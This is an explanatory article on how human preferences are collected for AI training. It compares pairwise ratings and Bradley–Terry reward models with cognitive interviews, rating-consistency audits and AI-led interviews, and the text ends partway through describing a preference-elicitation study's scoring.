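# Eliciting human values for AI training through interviews rather than pairwise ratings

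## Pairwise ratings, reward models and cognitive interviews

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. This alone does not make it helpful or considerate, so developers train it further, partly on people's judgments of its answers. The most common judgment is a pairwise rating, in which someone reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, usually with a single click. Developers treat large collections of these choices as a record of what people want from an AI model, and sometimes of what people value. Interviews are an older way to find out what people value. An interviewer can ask what a person meant by an answer, how sure they are of it, and how it fits with something they said earlier. Researchers have begun to ask whether such conversations would give better training data than pairwise ratings.

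### From a click to a score

Pairwise ratings are used in training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score for it, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In a game, the score comes from the rules, but there are no such rules for scoring the tact of a reply to a grieving user, and people cannot read every answer a model produces in training. Developers therefore use a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgments how to score the answers.

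The judgments come from annotators, people whom developers or their contractors pay to rate AI answers. *Preference Data*, Lambert's textbook chapter on RLHF, describes an early interface at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The annotator chatted with the model, chose between two possible replies, and could add notes. In many interfaces, annotators also grade their preference on a scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Anthropic's scale had eight points and no option for a tie. For training, though, the developers reduced the grade to a binary record of which answer won. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the record shows only which one the annotator thought was less bad.

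To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it in a few lines. Give each answer a positive number p for its strength, and let the chance that a judge prefers A to B be A's share of the total, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Then write each strength as p = e^r, so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative, which is what a neural network naturally puts out. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

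P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose people prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, and under the formula they equal e^(r_A − r_B), so the score gap is ln 3, about 1.10. An even split means a gap of zero, and a 90% preference means a gap of ln 9, about 2.20. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as scores of 101.10 and 100. A single score therefore has no meaning as a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

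The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. It scores both answers in each rated pair, and the training program computes a penalty, the loss, equal to −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.29 if the chosen answer scores 1.10 higher, and rises to 1.39 if the rejected answer scores 1.10 higher. Training lowers the average loss. When annotators split three to one on pairs that the reward model cannot distinguish from one another, the average loss is lowest if the majority's choice scores ln 3 (about 1.10) higher.

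In the last step, the AI model writes answers to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then trains the AI model to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The annotators take no part in this step, so whatever they meant by their choices affects the AI model only through the scores.

### What one click leaves out

A binary rating doesn't record how strong a preference is. An annotator who finds A a little clearer and an annotator who finds B dangerous both just choose A. When Meta trained Llama 2, it took strength into account by adding a margin to the reward model's loss, which called for a wider score gap when one answer was strongly preferred. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at scale, which is some evidence that reward models lose little without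 it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a reason to keep recording strength. Ten participants repeated their judgments three days later and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgments held up so poorly that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. The group was small, but the strength ratings helped the researchers separate firm choices from shaky ones.

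Pairwise ratings also leave out the reason for the choice. Someone worried about a headache may prefer the shorter of two replies because it is short, because it is calm, or because it mentions seeing a doctor. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the training objective contains only the label, not the qualities that decided it, so the reward model has to infer the reason from patterns across similar pairs. If the calm replies in the data also happen to be short, the model may end up rewarding brevity instead.

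Pairwise ratings hardly show whether an annotator was in doubt. A click can come from a person with no opinion (a non-attitude) or with a preference formed while answering (a constructed preference), and it looks the same as a click from someone with a settled view. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) notes that many labelling tasks have no "don't know" option. Adding one may not be enough. In an experiment the paper cites, half of the annotators had such an option, and fewer than three percent of them chose it. Annotators' behaviour may show signs of doubt instead. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to follow how annotators read before they chose. The annotators re-read an answer in roughly half of all trials. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement between annotators,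 and long reading times with lower agreement, a difference that the labels alone do not show.

A click also does not show how the annotator interpreted the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may understand as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. If the three disagree, this looks like a difference in values, but they may only have interpreted the question differently. Repeating the question will not reveal this, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues name cognitive interviews as one of the few methods that can reveal it.

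It is also somewhat unclear whose preference a click records. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF in 2022. Its developers wrote the annotators' instructions, answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and stated that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under those conditions, a click partly measures how well an annotator applies the developers' standard.

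### Why developers use clicks all the same

Lambert counts among the main reasons why preference data works that people find judging easier than writing. Most people can tell which of two poems is better even if they could write neither. Pairwise ratings are also easy to combine because they all have the same form, so a million of them can go into the Bradley–Terry formula without anybody having to interpret a sentence. They are still not cheap. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000 and running for about six weeks, with much of the early data thrown away. Interviews would have to compete with that on cost per useful judgment. Lambert's *Lecture 8* calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law" and lists richer kinds of feedback, such as marks on particular words and written critiques, but adds that developers seldom use them extensively because they are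 harder to collect.

By 2026, developers use pairwise ratings alongside AI feedback, in which a language model compares or scores answers, and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward, which is to score the answer on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add the results. For example, a reply about chest pain that scores 1 for urging medical help (weight 0.6) and 0.5 for a calm tone (weight 0.4) gets a reward of 0.8. The survey treats a constitution as a general rubric, a set of principles that applies to every request.

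Developers combine human judgments with written values or rubrics in different ways. Anthropic aims its later training at the values in a written constitution and also pays crowd workers for "preference selection", according to its *Claude Opus 5 system card*. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. The summary *Kimi K2* describes a Chinese model from 2025 whose developers trained an AI critic on preference datasets, then had it compare pairs of answers against several rubrics, some of them human-annotated. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses human preference pairs to train a model that writes rubrics. In *APTER* (2026), an AI judge applies rubrics grounded in expert knowledge, and human annotations can replace or calibrate its scores.

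Rubrics have not made human choices redundant. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) notes that rubric methods often depend on preference-labelled data or reference answers. *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes an alternative to the single-score reward model but still describes that model as standard in RLHF. Lambert says that the exact balance between human and AI preference data is unknown outside the companies that train the models.

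### Cognitive interviewing

Survey researchers had the same problem decades ago. They knew which boxes people had ticked but had little idea how people had chosen them. In *Laboratory-based Research on the Cognitive Aspects of Survey Methodology*, Lessler and Sirken wrote in 1985 that questionnaire design "remains essentially an art", while sampling and data processing had improved more. They looked to cognitive psychology for help. In 1983, a US body had brought the two fields together for a week in St. Michaels, Maryland, as the Committee on National Statistics recounts in *The Seminar*. This collaboration led to the cognitive interview, which researchers use to find out how a person understood a question and arrived at an answer.

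The theory behind cognitive interviewing comes from the psychologist Roger Tourangeau. In the seminar's *Background Papers*, by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, he divides answering into four steps: comprehension of the question, retrieval of relevant information from memory, judgment, and response (choosing among the options offered). Each step can fail. When people are asked whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks, some will take that to mean this calendar week and the one before. Some will remember two similar visits as one. Others will recall a visit but misjudge whether it falls within the two weeks, or will leave out a visit that embarrasses them. The steps don't always happen in this order, since a person may settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished the question.

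Eckman and colleagues argue that labelling is similar enough to filling in a web survey for the same theory to be useful. An annotator asked which of two answers is more helpful must decide what "helpful" covers, recall the instructions and what they know of the topic, and weigh considerations such as accuracy and warmth. They then choose A or B, and the click records only that choice.

Interviewers have two main ways of getting at the rest, and the first is thinking aloud. The interviewer reads out the question, the participant voices every thought on the way to an answer, and the interviewer adds little beyond "tell me what you're thinking". Willis (1999), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, suggests practising on a harmless task such as counting the windows at home. In Willis's example, a participant is asked how many times they have talked to a doctor in the last 12 months. They can't give a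 number because they don't know whether to count a neighbour who is a doctor, the children's pediatrician or a chiropractor. On a survey form, the same person would have had to give a number, and their confusion would have stayed hidden. However, many people simply answer the question and say no more, and thinking aloud makes people think harder than they normally would.

The other method is the probe, a question about the answer the participant just gave. Willis reports that researchers had come to favour probes, which require less participant training and keep the conversation on topic. *Cognitive Interviewing*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, gives a sample probe for each of the four steps, and all four can be adapted to pairwise ratings with small changes.

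| Step | Sample probe from CDC | A version for a pairwise rating |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | What do you think this term means? | What did "more helpful" mean to you here? |
| Retrieval | How did you remember that? | What came to mind as you compared the two answers? |
| Judgment | How sure are you about that? | How sure are you that A is better? |
| Response | How did you pick an answer to that? | Why "slightly better" and not "about the same"? |

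Interviewers write some probes in advance and think up others as they listen. Willis suspects that the best interviews mix the two, because the most productive questions often come from something the participant has just said.

### Repairing a question or collecting data

Interviews can serve AI training in two quite different ways, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

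A developer can interview annotators to improve a rating question. If the interviews show, for example, that annotators read "helpful" in three ways, the developer rewrites the instructions and the annotators resume rating. The transcripts are not used in training. Cognitive interviewing was developed to improve questions in this way, and Eckman and colleagues recommend it for testing the instructions and prompts that annotators see. A few dozen participants are enough. CDC gives 20 to 50 as typical and does not ask for a random sample, because the aim is to find problems rather than make estimates.

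A developer can also interview people and use the transcript itself as data. Participants explain what matters to them and why, and the developer turns their words into a training signal, for instance by giving them to a language model that scores behaviour. This is far more demanding than a repair interview, which only has to show that some wording may be faulty. The participants must represent the people whose values are at stake, and what they say must be a fair account of those values. Willis distinguishes the pretest interview, which is used to analyse questions, from the fielded interview, which is used to collect data. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, in *Cognitive Interviewing*, warn that results from cognitive interviews are not typically suitable for statistical estimation, and that participants in a laboratory are likely to think harder than people answering the real survey. Decades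 of survey practice therefore support interviews as a way to find faulty questions, but do not establish that a transcript is a better guide to someone's values than a set of their choices.

The case for using transcripts as data rests largely on three techniques that a single pairwise rating does not allow: asking follow-up questions, detecting uncertain answers, and probing contradictions. Whether these techniques yield better data depends on the measure. One measure is test–retest consistency, or how often a person gives the same answer to the same question later. Another is how well the data predict held-out choices, which researchers set aside as a test. A developer might care more about how the finished AI model behaves, or whether participants recognise their own views in it, and what each improvement costs. Data can do well on one measure and badly on another. An annotator who always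 reads "helpful" as "informative" can score perfectly on consistency while answering a different question from the one asked. A participant might give a full and honest account of their values that helps a model predict their next choice no better than assuming they choose as most people do.

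## Checking whether existing ratings measure preferences

Interviews cost more than ratings, so a developer needs some reason to think the ratings are faulty before paying for an alternative. Some faults are visible in existing ratings. If an annotator scores the same answer 10 once and 100 another time, at least one score is a poor guide to what that person wants. Survey researchers have compared repeated answers this way for sixty years, and Ghafouri and colleagues have now done so with two datasets of human ratings from AI research.

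### Missing opinions and improvised ones

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several political questions had little relation to the answers they had given months earlier. Many of them seemed to have no opinion to measure but had answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues, who review this research, note that these answers, called non-attitudes, neither predict what people do nor fit with their views on related matters. Well-informed people also give such answers to questions they have never thought about.

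The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made ranking of the options and build a preference when asked for one, out of whatever considerations come to mind. Their answer then depends on how the question is asked. In experiments with gambles, people chose one bet over another and then put a higher number on the bet they had turned down. People also choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. In AI training, the same annotators could rank two answers one way when they click on the better one and the other way when they score each out of 100.

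A constructed preference can still be worth learning from. Someone who picks the gentler of two replies in 75% of settings has a weak preference for gentleness, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent as a small score gap. It is a problem when the choice depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as which reply came first. Non-attitudes are worse, because there is no preference to recover, however often the developer repeats the question.

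### Four types of response and four checks

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, which call for different remedies. Their examples come from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people chatted with language models and scored the replies. In each row of the table, one annotator scored the same reply more than once.

| Type of response | Example and scores | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
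| Non-attitude | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's own words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

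To decide the type, the researchers looked at the scores and also asked whether anyone could plausibly care about the content and whether there was more than one reasonable way to judge it. A neutral reply about a celebrity might seem balanced one day and evasive the next, but they could think of no such explanation for the greeting's scores.

To find unstable responses in the first place, they propose four checks. A developer can show an annotator the same item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two answers, or compare the annotator's ratings of different items that involve the same value. The first three checks use the same simple measure:

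consistency = repeated items answered the same way / all repeated items.

For scores out of 100, "the same way" can mean within 15 points. In a choice between two answers, someone who clicks at random will repeat their earlier choice at a rate of about 0.5. An annotator with a weak preference, who independently picks A 75% of the time, will do so at a rate of 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. With 20, the standard error is about 0.11, which is small enough to distinguish a random clicker from colleagues who score 0.9, but too large to distinguish a weak preference from none.

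### What the audit found

In most rating datasets, people rarely rate the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used a language model to find pairs of similar items that one person had rated in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset in which 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

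The PluriHarms figure is too high to serve as an error rate. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. The researchers expected the second to get a higher harm score. An annotator who scored it 20 points higher agreed with them, but the gap still counted as one of the 240 differences. Going by the breakdown in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 were of this kind.

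The other three pairs are a fairer test, because both prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%). The share was only 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 24% for two requests about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. The average score also fell from about 80 to 65, which random carelessness would not cause, so the wording seems to have influenced many annotators in the same direction. Still, the test used only three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

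For PRISM, the paper also reports that the typical annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 19.9%. It is close to the result of a robustness check in the appendix, which counted 54.9% of 43,933 similar pairs as inconsistent. That larger set probably matched the prompts and ignored the replies. PRISM participants often scored several models' replies to the same prompt, and someone who gives different replies different scores is expressing a preference, so the 19.9% figure is safer to use.

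The researchers then narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as an unsettled genuine preference. Because all 44 pairs were selected for being inconsistent, the 57% does not measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. All 25 non-attitudes concerned factual questions or greetings, thanks and similar exchanges. Only four of the 44 cases involved values, and none was classed as a non-attitude. The method made this result likely, since the coders used the content to judge whether a preference was plausible. These cases do not show that such failures are common in the value judgments that matter most for AI, as the paper's abstract states. They do suggest that ratings of greetings are poor training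 data, which a developer can discard without interviewing anyone.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of prompts the same person had rated. A ratio near 1 means the scores varied about as much within a theme as they did across random prompts. Annotators with lower ratios, who were more consistent, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers also simulated majority votes by five annotators, with 50 points as the cut-off for "harmful". According to the paper, filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent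 half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. It gives no total, so it's unclear which count the percentage covers.

The ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency because it doesn't compare two ratings of the same prompt. An annotator might give 5 to a question about an executive's degree and 95 to a request for a stranger's home address. Both prompts concern privacy, so the annotator looks inconsistent within that theme, while a colleague who gives 80 to every privacy prompt looks consistent. The first annotator will also have a lower average. The paper reports that less consistent annotators are more permissive, and part of the reason may be that people who distinguish between prompts on the same theme find fewer of them harmful.

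The audit has two further limits for RLHF. First, it examines scores, while most reward models learn from pairwise ratings. Someone who scores a reply 87 and later 54 may have become stricter overall and still prefer it to the same alternative. But pairwise ratings are also unstable, as the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed, and people change their answers to repeated moral dilemmas. Second, the researchers did not retrain a reward model on the filtered data, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one.

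### Would a better noise model be enough?

Machine learning researchers are used to noisy data, and some will reply that they already have the tools to deal with it. A developer can add a reliability parameter β for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 1.10 higher than B, an annotator with β = 1 prefers A 75% of the time, and an annotator with β = 0.2 prefers it only 55% of the time. The training program estimates β together with the scores, so annotators whose choices look random have little effect on the scores. Similar parameters can identify items that get erratic ratings.

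Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that they fail to separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. A non-attitude contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference contains some as long as the wording stays the same. Developers should therefore discard non-attitudes but ask a better question when preferences are constructed, and they cannot tell the two apart from a single "noise" parameter. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the errors lean towards permissive harm judgments, so they would not cancel out as ordinary noise would.

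The argument about remedies is the more convincing of the two. Programs usually estimate β from how often an annotator agrees with everyone else, so a person with a firm minority view gets a low value, just like a person who clicks at random. Repeating items can distinguish the two, since only the person with the minority view will give the same answers again. The argument about permissiveness is weaker, partly because it rests on the doubtful ratio and partly because an annotator who is equally lenient towards both answers will still choose between them in the normal way.

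Repeating items costs little. In the paper's example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings, or $250 on a budget of $5,000. This is worth the expense even for a developer who trusts noise models, because it gives those models better data on reliability. At least 20 other items should come between the original and the repeat, so that annotators don't answer from memory.

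### Preferences that have little to do with values

A rating can pass all four checks and still reveal little about a person's values. PRISM participants wrote comments explaining their preferences, and Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals*, had a language model sort the reasons. They used only the conversations that were meant to be about values or controversial topics. Even there, just 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the participant's values. Helpfulness came up in 55.7%, factual accuracy in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%. (A comment could give several reasons.)

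The researchers also measured how much the preferred and rejected replies differed in the values they expressed. If participants were choosing based on values, they should have mentioned values more often as this difference grew. But the share of comments mentioning values did not rise steadily. From the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference to the quarter with the largest, it was 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%.

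The true influence of values may be greater than 11.4%. People don't always know or mention what moved them, and someone may call a reply "helpful" because it shares their outlook. But participants seldom said that values drove their choices, so a developer who treats each PRISM preference as an expression of values is relying on an assumption.

People can also give the same answer for different reasons. For their Re³Culture dataset, Yao and colleagues had more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore rank the values behind their answers to concrete questions. Two participants wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore cared most about accuracy, and the one from China cared most about public safety and social order. An AI model that learned only their shared answer could not predict what either would want when accuracy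 and order conflict.

Asking people about their values in general terms didn't work well. Participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Ranking values case by case gave a clearer but still limited signal. A language model judged that 95.3% of the written answers fitted the values that participants had ranked, and that 84.5% still fitted after the researchers swapped the top two. This gives interviewers a reason to ask about particular cases and to have people explain their answers, because a list of values leaves much of what they think unspecified.

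### Steady annotators who read the question differently

None of the four checks reliably catches annotators who each consistently apply their own reading of "helpful". Such differences can distort a reward model even if nobody disagrees about values. Suppose everyone finds answer A more informative and answer B more comforting. If half of the annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and the other half take it to mean comforting, the choices split evenly and the score gap is zero. The reward model learns that the answers are equally good, although no annotator thinks so. If three annotators take it to mean informative for every one who takes it to mean comforting, A scores 1.10 higher, so the gap depends on who happened to be rating. A developer might respond to the split by building personalised models, which would make sense if the annotators wanted different things, but here would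 only preserve a misunderstanding about what "helpful" means.

Survey researchers have measured the effect that Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate with "helpful", using a different term. *An experimental test of the effectiveness of cognitive interviewing in pretesting questionnaires* (Lenzner, Hadler and Neuert, 2022) describes ten interviews about a question planned for a German survey, in which people would rate their "financial knowledge" from 1 to 7. Some participants took the term to mean subjects such as stock markets, while others thought of household budgets, and the first group rated themselves lower. The researchers then put the question to 1,110 people in a web survey and asked what they had considered. About 26% had thought mainly of complex finance and rated themselves 3.74 on average, while another 38% had thought mainly of their own money and averaged 4.52. This matched the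 pattern in the interviews, but the ratings alone would not have shown that people understood the term differently.

### Interviewing annotators about one question

Suppose a user writes that they have failed a nursing exam for the second time and don't know what to do. A developer shows annotators two answers and asks, "Which answer is more helpful?" Answer A gives a six-week revision plan. Answer B acknowledges the disappointment, asks what went wrong and suggests waiting a few days before deciding anything. Annotators are split, and they make the same choices when the developer shows them the pair again.

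The developers should first write down what the question is meant to measure, because otherwise they have no standard for calling an interpretation wrong. For example, "helpful" might be meant to cover both practical use and emotional support. If the developers can't agree on this, they know the question is unclear before the first interview.

Cibelli Hibben and de Jong cite general guidance of 5 to 15 interviews per round and advise at least two rounds, with a week or more for each. Participants should differ in ways that might affect how they read the question, but they need not be typical. The developer could invite five annotators who consistently choose A and five who consistently choose B, from more than one country. An interview should last about an hour and never more than 90 minutes, which leaves time for only a handful of rating pairs. The most useful pairs are the ones annotators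 disagree on.

The interviewer shows the pair on the normal rating screen and asks the annotator to think aloud. One annotator might say, "The plan is something they can use, the other one is just being nice," and another, "You don't give someone a timetable on a day like that." The annotator chooses before the interviewer asks any follow-up questions, so that the questions can't influence the choice.

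The interviewer then probes how the annotator understood the question. They can start by asking "What does 'helpful' mean to you in this question?" or by having the annotator put the question in their own words. They should avoid asking "Did you think about emotional support?", because it suggests an interpretation that the annotator may never have considered. Probing right after each choice catches thoughts while they are fresh. But someone who has just defined "helpful" aloud will probably apply that definition to the next pair, so the developer should keep choices from these sessions out of the training data.

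Questions about why someone holds a view need more care. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong report that people have limited access to the basis of their attitudes, and in swapped-choice experiments people have explained choices they never made. In a repair interview, the developer can mostly avoid this problem, because it is enough to learn how the annotator understood the question and whether the available options let them express their view.

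For the analysis, the developer could follow the procedure of Lenzner and colleagues. Two researchers independently labelled what each participant had said, grouped the labels into types of problem and drafted new wordings. They then met two other colleagues to settle on a recommendation. In the nursing example, suppose four annotators took "helpful" to mean useful information, four took it to mean emotional support, and two weighed both. The developer can either add a definition, such as "By helpful we mean both practical use and emotional support", or split the question in two, asking which answer gives the user more to act on and which responds better to the user's feelings.

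The developer needs to test either repair before treating it as finished. A second round of interviews can show whether new annotators read the new version as intended. The developer can then randomly give half of the annotators the old wording and half the new wording, and ask both groups what they considered. If the definition works, more people in the group with the new wording will report weighing both aspects. The developer should also repeat some items to see whether the new wording makes choices more consistent.

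### How well the repairs work

Cognitive interviews are fairly good at finding real problems. Lenzner and colleagues also describe a 1997 study by Willis and Schechter, who used interviews to predict how people would answer the original and revised versions of five questions, and were right about four. *Evaluating Survey Questions* (Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau, 2012) compared five ways of evaluating 15 survey questions, one of which was a set of 45 cognitive interviews. The methods often identified different questions as the worst, but the interview results agreed considerably with estimates of validity, which were based on how well the answers correlated with answers to related questions.

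The interviews are less reliable on the details. In earlier research that Yan and colleagues review, two organisations interviewed people about the same questions, and the shares of interviews in which they found a problem with each question correlated at 0.68. In another study, three teams using their own versions of the method found different numbers and types of problems. Some of these may have been false alarms, since asking participants to define a word may make them notice ambiguities that never troubled them before. A developer therefore shouldn't rewrite a question just because one annotator stumbled over it. The thesis *A Comparison of Ex-Ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions* recommends using several methods together because they detect different types of problems. For the same reason, it makes sense to combine repeated ratings, which reveal instability,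 with interviews, which reveal differences in interpretation.

The evidence that rewriting helps is much weaker. Lenzner and colleagues added a definition of financial knowledge to their question and gave the new version to 1,090 people. They wanted the definition to make people think of both complex finance and their own money, but the share who did so was 33.9% with the old wording and 32.7% with the new one. More people thought only of their own finances, which took up most of the definition. Answers to the new version correlated slightly more strongly with sensible financial behaviour and life satisfaction, but the differences were not statistically significant.

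Other attempts had mixed results. Of the three teams that found different problems, only one produced a revised questionnaire with fewer problems than the original. In a telephone survey, interviewers reported that revised questions gave respondents less trouble but were harder for the interviewers to use. That survey had combined cognitive interviews with other methods, so it's hard to say how much the cognitive interviews contributed.

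Definitions may fail because people don't read them. Eckman and colleagues note that survey respondents tend to skip instructions, especially when they think they already know what a term means, and "helpful" is such a term. Splitting the question has better support. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment by Kern and colleagues in which some annotators judged on a single screen whether a tweet contained hate speech or offensive language, while others answered the two questions on separate screens. The separate screens led annotators to report more of both, and models trained on those labels performed better on several measures. This shows that the layout of a rating task can affect the finished model, although the change didn't come from interviews and the task was labelling tweets, not comparing AI answers. For the nursing question, splitting the rating into two questions looks like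 a better first attempt than adding a definition, although the developer would then have to decide how much each should count.

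## Asking follow-up questions

Even a repaired rating question collects only clicks, so a developer who wants participants' own words as training data needs to interview them. Human interviewers are expensive, so researchers have used language models instead. An AI interviewer can ask adaptive follow-ups, which depend on what the participant has just said, while a survey form asks everyone the same fixed ones. In the nursing example, one annotator chose the revision plan because the user could act on it. A fixed follow-up would be "Why did you choose this answer?" An adaptive one might be "Would you still choose the plan if the user had said they couldn't stop crying?"

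### How an AI interviewer picks its next question

Most AI interviewers rely on a language model to write each question, without a formula for what makes a question good. A program sends the model written instructions, called a prompt, along with the conversation so far, and shows the participant the question it returns. The program then adds the participant's reply to the transcript and sends everything again. The questions adapt because the model receives all the earlier answers each time.

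The program also needs a rule for when to leave a topic. For interviews about why people don't own shares, Chopra and Haaland (2023), in *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, wrote a plan that listed the topics and the number of probes for each. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote that many probes on a topic and then moved on to the next. Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues (2026), in *The AI interviewer*, left the decision to the language model. After every answer, the model judges whether key information is missing and, if so, writes one question about the gap, up to five times per topic. The system in *Evaluating a large language model-powered system for semi-structured interview in health research*, by Currie, Liu and colleagues (2026), moves on as soon as an answer is relevant, even if it is incomplete, and asks for clarification only when an answer is unclear or off-topic.

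The same participant would produce different data under each rule. "I value honesty" is a relevant answer to a question about values, so Currie and colleagues' system would probably move on. Panfilova and colleagues' system would probably ask what honesty means in practice. Chopra and Haaland's would keep probing until it had asked its set number of follow-up questions, even if the participant had nothing to add.

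To see how well language models make these decisions, Panfilova and colleagues gave six models from autumn 2025 the transcripts of ten interviews in Russian, each with the same 54 main questions. Three psycholinguists then judged 1,658 follow-ups and 1,275 decisions not to ask one. They approved of 85% to 93% of the decisions to move on, depending on the model, and considered more than 80% of each model's questions open and non-leading. The models differed more in how often they asked follow-ups. Grok 4 asked about 46 per interview and GPT-5 Chat about 19. The psycholinguists judged GPT-5 Chat's follow-ups necessary most often and Grok 4's least often. In one interview, Grok 4 brought up the participant's high neuroticism score 24 times. However, another language model answered the follow-ups in the participant's place, so the experiment tested only the questions, not how people would have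 replied.

### Five minutes of questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether such questions help a model predict a particular person's decisions. Their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), is generative because a language model writes the questions instead of taking them from a list, and active because each question depends on the earlier answers. They compared three kinds of question, shown here with examples adapted from conversations about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

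| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Open question | How does extreme hunger affect whether stealing bread is wrong? |
| Yes-or-no question | Is it ethical to steal bread for a starving child? |
| Generated edge case | You steal from a large company that won't notice, to feed a family that can't find food. Is that ethical? |

Participants could answer all three in as many words as they liked. Besides bread, the researchers covered which online articles a participant would want to read and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. None of these has one correct answer that a model could have learned in training, so the model had to learn about the individual.

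Each participant spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions. They then answered yes or no to a set of test cases, such as new articles or new situations involving bread. These answers were the held-out choices. GPT-4 received the transcript and one test case at a time, and estimated the probability that the participant had said yes.

The study had 388 participants, each using one method in one domain. Most groups had about 30 members, but the three GATE groups for email addresses had only 19 or 20. In every domain, a comparison group had five minutes to write a paragraph describing their preferences. For articles, two further groups labelled existing news articles as interesting or not, one using random articles and the other using articles chosen for their variety. The researchers tested labelling only on articles because they had no ready supply of examples for bread or email addresses.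 Nobody made pairwise ratings, so the study did not directly compare GATE with the usual data for RLHF.

The score was the probability that GPT-4 had given to the participant's real answer. If GPT-4 put the chance of a yes at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. To reward speed, the researchers tracked how much the average score rose during the five minutes and measured the area under the resulting curve. If a method raises the score steadily by 0.10 over one minute and the score then levels off, the area is 0.45. If the same rise takes four minutes, the area is 0.30.

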